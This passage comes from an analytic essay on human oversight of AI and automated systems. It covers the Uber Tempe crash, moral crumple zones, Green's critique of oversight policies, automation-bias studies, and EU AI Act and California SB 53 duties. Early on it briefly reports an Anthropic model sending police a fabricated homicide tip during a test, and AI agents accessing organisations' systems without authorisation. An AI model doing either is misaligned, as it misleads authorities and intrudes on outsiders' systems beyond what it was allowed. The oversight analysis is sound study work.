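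As evidence that the changes work, Kwon cited a breach involving the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service the week before the hearing. OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and it happened while OpenAI was preparing to apologise to an Australian committee for being slow. A better test would be how quickly OpenAI notifies a small organisation in a country where it faces no scrutiny.

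OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 to find past incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations around the world. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, or over $15 million a month, which gives some idea of how expensive it is to search old records for warnings that nobody noticed at the time.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said Anthropic would report any such access "within a matter of days, or sooner". He could not say whether customers had used Anthropic's models on those systems, because the company keeps no data from some customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

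Three days later Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through an online form during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic may still have met Orr's standard if its staff found the tip late and then reported it within days. This would make little difference to the police, who had a false lead in the case for two months.

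## Systems designed mainly for the accountable decision-maker

An executive who once missed an important warning may respond by asking for more paperwork. Suppose she orders a named doctor to review every sepsis alert that nurses dismiss and sign a form for each. She can then tell her board that a doctor reviews all 200 alerts dismissed each day, and if a patient dies, she can produce the signed form.

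The doctor has an hour a day to review the nurse's dismissals, or 18 seconds per alert. His screen shows the alert's score and her reason for dismissing it but not the patient's chart, and the policy doesn't specify whether he may overrule her. So he signs off on her dismissals. This is nominal approval, meaning formal approval by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. Fixing only one of these problems may not help much. For example, if the hospital added the chart to his screen, he would still have only 18 seconds to read it.

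The executive may be sincere. Lawyers and regulators ask for policies and named reviewers, and a hospital can set those up in a week, but finding out whether a reviewer catches mistakes takes months. The forms look the same whether or not the reviewer catches any, so 18,000 signatures a quarter are evidence only that the safeguard exists. A legal commentary on AI agents at Mondaq more harshly describes people who approve work they cannot evaluate as the loop's "decorative trim".

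### The moral crumple zone

If a patient dies after a dismissed alert, the doctor is recorded as responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person can become a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. They protect the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The arrangement may be deliberate or accidental.

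One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but argues that the attention they received hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

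Blame for negligence is different, because a negligent person failed to take care that they could reasonably have taken. The doctor isn't negligent if he misses something that appears only in a chart he cannot see. If he signs all 200 forms without looking at the screen, he is negligent, and it is fair to blame him for that. It would still be unfair to blame him for the decision to give him 18 seconds, because that share of the blame belongs to the executive.

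### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and cameras.

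| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software reclassifies her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and discards her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back from braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
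| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The operator was plainly at fault. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had given her at least three weeks' training. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash. The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators reported unusual events, but its data showed that she hadn't touched it for about 19 minutes.

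Uber had also removed other safeguards and was relying on her to make up for their absence. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down a lot. Uber's software would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe if it could no longer prevent it.

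About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). If a lone operator looks away 5% of the time, nobody is watching for one in 20 of the hazards that the software mishandles. Adding a second operator who looks away equally often, but independently of the first, reduces that to one in 400. The benefit at Uber would have been smaller because the second operator also had to attend to a laptop, although having a colleague in the next seat makes it harder to watch television.

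Uber had good reason to expect lapses. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos. The policy, training programme and cameras would have looked reassuring in a report to Uber's leaders, but the company made little effort to check whether operators were watching the road.

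In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The safety driver doesn't fit Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone neatly, because she could have stopped the car. It was fair to hold her responsible for watching a show. But the people who disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and removed her colleague from the car also made the death more likely, and no court convicted any of them. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

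The missing safeguards were feasible. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar's frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so the later tests don't prove that the new braking would have worked smoothly at the old speed.

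### Green's argument

Uber chose to rely on its operator, but governments often require this kind of arrangement. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument against relying on them runs roughly as follows:

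1. People often cannot do the oversight that these policies assign to them.
2. Policies that assume they can make flawed systems look acceptable, and move the blame for failures from leaders to front-line staff.
3. So an institution should have to justify using a system, and show that any human oversight of it works, before it begins.

To support the first premise, Green cites evidence that people accept bad advice and override good advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Agencies also typically buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff,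 which makes it odd to ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Some evidence favors human overrides. Green mentions a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool used to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. A reviewer can also have information that the algorithm lacks, even if the algorithm predicts better on average. And a judge who detains a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may give public safety more weight than its designers did. But that difference in values wouldn't explain why the same score leads to harsher treatment for Black defendants.

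Green acknowledges that better design may help, for instance by requiring people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. His first premise is therefore best read as a claim about what usually happens, which an agency could rebut with good evidence about its own reviewers.

### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers correct an AI system that discriminates in hiring and lending. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants, as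 well as experts on fair AI and policymakers.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. The professionals' oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own biases still affected the results. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

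A reviewer's disagreement with the system helps only if she rejects the right recommendations, even if disagreeing nearly half the time makes her look independent. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are discriminatory, and a reviewer follows 55% of each kind. She accepts 110 discriminatory recommendations and 440 fair ones, so 20% of the recommendations she accepts are still discriminatory. She decides the other 450 cases using her own judgment, which may be no fairer.

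The research centre has described the result in different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both can be true, because some of that 55% must be cases where people would have made the same choice without advice. But overseers can't have ignored the advice completely, since the fair system made their choices less biased. A bank that wanted to lend more fairly would apparently have done better to choose the fair system than to rely on staff to correct the unfair one.

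In another experiment, University of Washington researchers asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices did mirror the system's racial bias, even when that bias was moderate.

Part of the difficulty may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A manager who accepts a recommendation to hire a man instead of an equally qualified woman may have done nothing wrong. Someone who compares 1,000 recommendations can see whether the system consistently prefers men. A company that asks each manager to check for bias one applicant at a time is relying on people who can't see that pattern.

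### Whether oversight policies excuse bad systems

Green's second premise is about how leaders use human review. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that such a program is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that if it does change them, it needs a better safeguard than the court's confidence in judges.

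He also describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The companies that supplied the technology also blamed the police who used it. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The chief was partly right. Police can use a source that is wrong 96% of the time as a lead, provided somebody investigates properly before arresting anyone. On average, they would have to rule out 24 people for each correct match. But the investigation is then the safeguard, so before letting his detectives use the system, the chief should have had evidence that they were investigating well. Green would go further and ban police facial recognition, because he thinks it violates civil liberties however carefully people use it.

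A weakness of the second premise is that these examples show leaders using human review as a defence, but not that they would have rejected the systems without it. Without human review, some agencies might have automated the decision completely, which could have been worse for the people affected. Finding out would require comparing agencies with and without such policies.

### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

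Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency writes a justification for using the algorithm at all. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, and consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement may make the decisions worse. In cases between these, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

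Those tests would start with members of the public in a laboratory, then move to the staff who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the justification and could refuse permission. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something like this for surveillance technology.

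One objection is that delay also harms people. If a good tool would prevent ten mistakes a month, six months of testing and hearings would let 60 happen. Green replies that an agency can improve its decisions in other ways while it waits, but those may not work as well. Asking for less proof would make sense where a mistake is minor and easy to reverse, and his proposal applies only above a certain level of risk.

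The justification could become another formality. The agency that wants the system writes the report, and councillors may not have the expertise to challenge it, so they could be in the same position as the doctor with 18 seconds. Public review helps only if the reviewers have time, independent advice and real power to reject the system.

Someone could also accept both of Green's premises and conclude that institutions should improve the oversight. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, takes roughly this view. It treats human oversight as necessary, but warns that it may remain an illusion of control unless its conditions are explicit, and recommends controls built into the institution instead of approval after the fact. Green answers that even perfect reviewers can't fix a system that should not exist, because an accurate tool for an unjust purpose is still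 unjust, and good oversight makes it easier to defend. This is a strong argument for asking whether to use a system before asking who will check it, but a weaker one for distrusting human review of a system with an acceptable purpose, such as a sepsis alarm.

### What makes a record useful

Organisations still need formal records, because without them an inquiry has to rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. In Tempe, the camera, the tablet's log and the phone's streaming history disproved the operator's account. Uber's records also showed when it had removed the second operator and how many other operators it had caught using their phones. Uber said that managers spot-checked the videos at random, but it recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody could establish how often managers had looked.

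Records can also protect junior staff. If the hospital's log shows that the doctor had 18 seconds per alert and no access to the chart, he can explain why he missed a dying patient. A named reviewer also knows, at least, that the review is her job.

A record of oversight is useful if it would look different had the oversight failed. "Reviewed by Dr Smith" is not enough, because he can write it whatever he did. A better record includes what he could see, how long he spent, what he was allowed to change, what he decided and why, and what happened to the patient afterwards. Suppose that in a month he reviews 6,000 dismissed alerts and sends nurses back to 90 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis. Another 60 patients whose alerts he left dismissed also turn out to have sepsis. He has caught a third of the sepsis cases that reached him, and spent about one hour reviewing alerts for each case he caught.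 The executive can now decide whether to give him more time, change how he works or spend the money on another nurse.

How often the doctor disagrees with the nurses would be a poor substitute. Some guidance in Green's survey treats a reviewer who agrees with an algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. That is a reasonable warning sign, but if the hospital set a target for disagreement, the doctor could meet it by sending nurses to patients at random.

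The record should cover the executive's decisions too. Uber told investigators that moving to one operator was an "operational decision" that let it test more cars. Investigators would also want to know who approved it, what that person knew about operators using their phones, and what was supposed to do the second operator's job of watching the road.

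## How law divides the duties to inform and to oversee

A hospital can decide what records to keep about its own staff, but it depends on the vendor for much of what it knows about a sepsis alarm. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers (here the vendor and the hospital) to pass on some of what they know. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second is systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A sepsis alarm sold in Europe would probably fall into the second group.

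### When the duties begin

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, 12 months later than planned.

The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing the articles on incident reports and explanations, so read literally, those articles have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so it is hard to see which systems the articles could cover before then. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, interprets incident reporting as starting on the later dates, which seems the sensible reading.

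An alarm already in use may be exempt for longer. In guidance written before the amendment, the European Commission said the Act would apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if someone significantly modified them, although systems meant for public authorities would have to comply by the end of 2030.

### What the vendor must tell the hospital

Article 13, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, requires the vendor to supply instructions that are complete, correct and comprehensible to the deployer. The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate it was in testing, what could make it less accurate and what risks could arise from foreseeable misuse. They must also cover maintenance, logs and human oversight measures.

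Such instructions would have solved only some of the problems with the Epic sepsis model. The vendor has to say which accuracy metrics it used, but it can choose them, so it could report the AUC and leave out the share of alerts that are correct. It has to report results for particular patient groups only "when appropriate". Its figures also come from its own tests, which may not show how the alarm performs on this hospital's patients.

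The instructions also go to the hospital as an organisation. The hospital has to follow them when it uses the alarm, so somebody there needs to read them, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to show them to the nurse.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state.

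This covers most of what an operator needs, except time. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", so a regulator could argue that oversight must be fast enough, but the article sets no time limit.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The requirement may therefore not apply where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

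Article 26 requires the hospital itself to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A doctor who has 18 seconds to review each dismissed alert and no clear power to overrule the nurse would seem to lack the necessary support and authority, whatever his job title. The hospital must also monitor the alarm and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though an executive who reviews the alarm once a year may need them for longer.

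Article 4, on AI literacy, covers staff more broadly and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the EU weakened it. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that staff who operate and use AI were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital that runs a sensible course has probably complied even if half the nurses still misunderstand the alarm's score. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The stricter requirement for competent overseers remains, but only for high-risk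 systems.

### Warnings and incident reports

If a hospital has reason to think the alarm may endanger patients even when staff use it as instructed, Article 26 requires the hospital to tell the vendor and the regulator without undue delay, and to suspend use of the alarm.

After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately tell the vendor and then the regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the vendor to report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or if the breach harmed people in several countries.

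The vendor can send an incomplete report first, so an unfinished investigation doesn't excuse missing the deadline. Until it has told the regulator, the vendor also can't alter the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. But like OpenAI's disclosure deadlines, the reporting deadlines don't shorten the time before anyone notices an incident, because they run from the day the vendor or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of it.

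For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If a patient died because of a faulty sepsis alarm, the vendor's duty to report the death would come from the EU's separate rules on medical devices.

### What affected people can find out

A deployer must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 also gives a person the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

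Someone denied a bank loan because of a credit score could use this right, but a patient whose sepsis the alarm missed probably could not. If the alarm is high-risk only because it is a medical device, it isn't in Annex III, and these articles require neither the notice nor the explanation. Even if it were in Annex III, the patient would have to show that someone made a decision based on its output, which is difficult when no alert appeared. The patient may have rights under other laws, such as data protection or medical negligence law.

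### Who must tell whom

The table covers the duties in Articles 4, 13, 14, 17, 26, 73 and 86. Article 17, on the vendor's internal management, comes up again below. "Empty" means that none of these articles creates a duty, although another law might.

| Who receives the information | What the provider must give them | What the deployer must give them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Not applicable | Warnings of risks and serious incidents (26) |
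| Provider's leaders | Defined responsibilities, but no set report (17) | **Empty** |
| Deployer, as an organisation | Instructions for use (13) | Not applicable |
| Deployer's overseers | A system they can understand, monitor and stop (14) | Training and support (26), help with AI literacy (4) |
| Deployer's other users | **Empty** | Help with AI literacy (4) |
| Deployer's leaders | **Empty** | **Empty** |
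| Regulators | Reports of serious incidents (73) | Warnings of risks and serious incidents (26) |
| Workers subject to the system, and their representatives | **Empty** | Notice before the employer starts using it (26) |
| People affected by decisions | **Empty** | For Annex III systems, notice (26) and an explanation on request (86) |
| Outsiders whose computers an AI agent enters | **Empty** | **Empty** |

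Some empty cells are reasonable. A vendor doesn't know which patients its alarm has scored, so the hospital is better placed to tell them. The gaps in the last row are harder to defend, because an organisation like Services Australia after the Medicare breach may not learn that an agent has been inside its systems unless it is told.

### The deployer's own leaders

None of these articles ensures that the executive who approved the alarm hears about its failures. Article 26 comes closest, because an overseer can hardly have real authority unless somebody senior grants it. But the warnings it requires go to people outside the hospital. The informatics team could comply fully by suspending the alarm and reporting a dangerous fault to the vendor and the regulator, and the executive might first hear about it from the regulator.

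Article 17 requires the vendor to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for complying with the Act. The system must include procedures for monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents, as well as an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The vendor therefore has to decide what its managers are responsible for when something goes wrong. A hospital that deploys the product has no equivalent duty. The European Commission says the Act does not require companies to have any particular internal governance or an AI officer, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

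Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess how certain Annex III systems could affect fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists this assessment among the deployer's duties. Article 27 requires the assessment to describe the deployer's internal governance arrangements if a risk materialises. To do this properly, a public body would have to decide who is told about a failure, but the article doesn't require that person to be one of the body's leaders.

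Banks and other financial firms can meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules directly address management's duties, so a bank's leaders may hear more about problems with a system than a hospital's leaders do. Outside the EU, the British duties on senior managers and the Delaware duties on directors also give leaders reason to set up a way to learn about problems.

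The EU could have required each deployer to name one person to receive serious warnings, and let it decide how to organise everything else. Without that requirement, an executive who has never heard of a problem may not see the need for a reporting line until after a fine. There is still a case for leaving reporting lines to deployers, because a hospital that could face a fine has a reason to tell its leaders about problems. A clinic with two doctors doesn't need a formal reporting line either, though it could meet the requirement by naming one of the doctors.

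### Who is responsible for automation bias

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain why the provision names this bias and not others, such as algorithm aversion.

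Their main criticism is that the Act gives the duty to the provider, while automation bias occurs at the deployer, where its causes include heavy workloads, tiredness and poor training. The Act does this because European product safety law concentrates on whoever makes the product. A vendor can improve the alarm's screen and explain the bias in the instructions, but it can't reduce a nurse's workload.

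Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers already share the duty. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support, and if lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name in the Act, awareness of it is plausibly part of that competence. A hospital would then have to address the bias as far as it controls the causes. This interpretation is reasonable, but a hospital could reply that lawmakers named automation bias in the provider's article but not in the deployer's.

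Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. The doctor with 18 seconds per alert could know all about the bias and still have no time to disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may simply add a notice about it. They argue that this isn't enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures should make the bias less likely.

A provider might also protect itself by designing a system that reports so much uncertainty about its outputs that overseers reject good ones. The provider would look diligent, while the deployer and the people affected would suffer from the extra mistakes.

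Proving a breach would be difficult. Suppose a careful reviewer misses one wrong output in ten. A single miss would then prove little. Missing four out of ten wrong outputs would be better evidence that something is wrong, because a careful reviewer would miss that many only about 1% of the time. Even then, the cause might be an impossible workload rather than too much trust in the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could study working conditions and check timestamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

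The court also has to know which outputs were wrong, and people sometimes disagree about that. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider of hiring software treats a group's results as fair if its selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer with ten male and ten female applicants invites four men and three women to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably think the process was fair. The overseer would have to apply EU discrimination law, which relies less on statistical thresholds, instead of the provider's 80% threshold. If she accepts the software's list, it isn't obvious that she has made a mistake, let alone a biased one.

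The duty may not apply to some systems. The Act lets a provider decide for itself that an Annex III system isn't high-risk in certain circumstances, for example if the system isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Yet automation bias could lead that person to change a sound judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim this exception.

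Complying with the AI Act's oversight rules may not satisfy data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even if an employee formally makes the decision. A lender could therefore train its staff on automation bias, assign a competent overseer and still make what the law regards as an automated decision.

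Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. They chose standards partly because an amendment to Article 14 seemed unlikely. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but Article 14 still requires only awareness of bias.

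### The draft standards

European standards bodies are drafting EN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU formally adopts it for the Act, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so its details may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) lists the standard's topics, which include how oversight fits into risk management, how to build it into a system, what the deployer should do and what the instructions should say. VDE, a German technology association, sells advice on complying with the Act.

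The most useful addition may be that the instructions would specify the competence the deployer's overseers need. The Act requires "necessary" competence but doesn't define it for a sepsis alarm. If the vendor has to define it, the hospital can check whether its informatics team qualifies, and the executive can ask for the result.

VDE also summarises Article 14 as requiring the "prevention of automation bias", which is stronger than the article's text. A standard requiring prevention would come close to what Laux and Ruschemeier want, while one requiring only a warning label would confirm their fears.

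None of the topics expressly covers the deployer's leaders, although the part on the deployer's measures could include a way for warnings to reach them. A separate draft, prEN 18286, covers the quality management system in Article 17. VDE says the draft calls for a compliance strategy that assigns responsibility to top management, which again means the provider's management.

### Rules for the developers of advanced AI

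Developers of the most advanced models face further rules, some of which do direct information to their leaders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to defining who is responsible for these risks at each level of the company. Executives are responsible for managing the risks, and the board or a similar independent body oversees how the company does so. Internal or external reviewers tell that body whether the safeguards are adequate, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on executives for information.

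The European Commission cannot punish a company for declining to sign the code, but it can enforce the legal duties that the code is meant to fulfil. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A company that ignored its board's role would therefore risk enforcement if the Commission found out.

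California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and critical safety incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

SB 53 is unusual in requiring a regular report to a company's leaders. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must share those concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a concern accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the rules on publication and incident reports, and employees can sue over retaliation.

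A quarterly report is too slow for an emergency, but it makes it harder for a director to say that nobody told her about a long-standing problem. The internal channel covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law's rules for developers, so an employee worried about an agent that had read some files on a government website might not be able to use it. The law does not require anything similar of a hospital that buys AI.

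On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies carry it out well, the auditor could tell directors what managers had missed or withheld. The accord would again mainly benefit the developers' own leaders, unless the companies publish the audit findings.

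The accord is voluntary, so the government could not fine a company for skipping an audit. A company that advertised its audits and never held them might face a consumer protection claim for deceiving its customers. But that claim would depend on what the company had told them, so one that quietly let its audits become less thorough would face much less legal risk.

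## How to design oversight for all three groups

The AI Act requires a hospital to appoint competent overseers for a high-risk system, but it leaves the hospital to decide how they work with everyone else. For a sepsis alarm, the hospital has to decide who watches it, who hears about its failures and who can switch it off. The framework by Gaube and colleagues is a good starting point, but it needs an addition for the executive.

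### The layered framework

The framework begins with a task layer, made up of the work, the AI system that helps with it, the people who do it and the rules they follow. For sepsis detection on a ward, these are finding sepsis, the alarm, the nurses and the hospital's sepsis protocol. An oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own task, tools, staff and rules. Gaube and colleagues argue that this layer often needs at least the three parts described earlier: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight.

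Staff in each part follow the same loop. They monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see whether the intervention worked. They can also pass a problem on. A nurse who sees three odd scores in one night can override each of them, but she can't tell that a laboratory feed has failed, so she flags the scores to the informatics team.

In each part, overseers, like any operator, need timely information that they can notice and interpret, and the authority and means to act on it. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording all this, and they filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and head scans. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did these exercises on paper with their own template, so the results suggest that it helps people find gaps, but not that it prevents harm.

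The nurse is a user in the framework's task layer, and she does real-time oversight when she overrides a score. The informatics team does systemic oversight. The executive has no obvious place. In the example about head scans, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers can suspend the software, while regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies enforce the rules. Hospital leadership appears only as one of the groups that the staff doing systemic oversight coordinate with. A hospital could follow the example and still have nobody whose job is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

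Other frameworks have the same gap. *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments* (Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues) examined what AI governance guidance requires of leaders, engineers and operators. The guidance rarely assigns anyone to accept residual risk, declare a system ready or authorise its suspension, and it seldom explains how operators' logs and incident reports should reach leaders. In the paper's example, engineers test a tool on one secure network and operators run it on another, so the engineers' notes on its limitations may not reach the operators. Leaders approve the tool from a summary. Each group's evidence looks adequate, but nobody could reconstruct why the organisation thought the tool was safe. The paper studied a small set of documents rather than organisations at work, so it doesn't show how much damage these omissions do.

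*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) suggests a way to fill the gap by treating oversight as nested control loops at several levels of an organisation. The executive could run a slower loop around the others. She would set limits on how staff use the alarm, compare the results with those limits, and change the limits, the budget or the contract when the results are poor.

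### What the vendor and the hospital should supply

A hospital can only build its oversight on the features its vendor provides. Passi and Singh recommend that the builders of AI agents let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, provide controls and explain clearly what each one does, and adjust the amount of detail to the person. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full trace of an agent's actions, while a novice may do better with a summary and automatic warnings.

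The same advice applies to a sepsis alarm. A nurse who clicks on a score should see which test results raised it and how old they are. An analyst who moves the alert threshold should see, before confirming the change, how many more septic patients the alarm would have missed last month.

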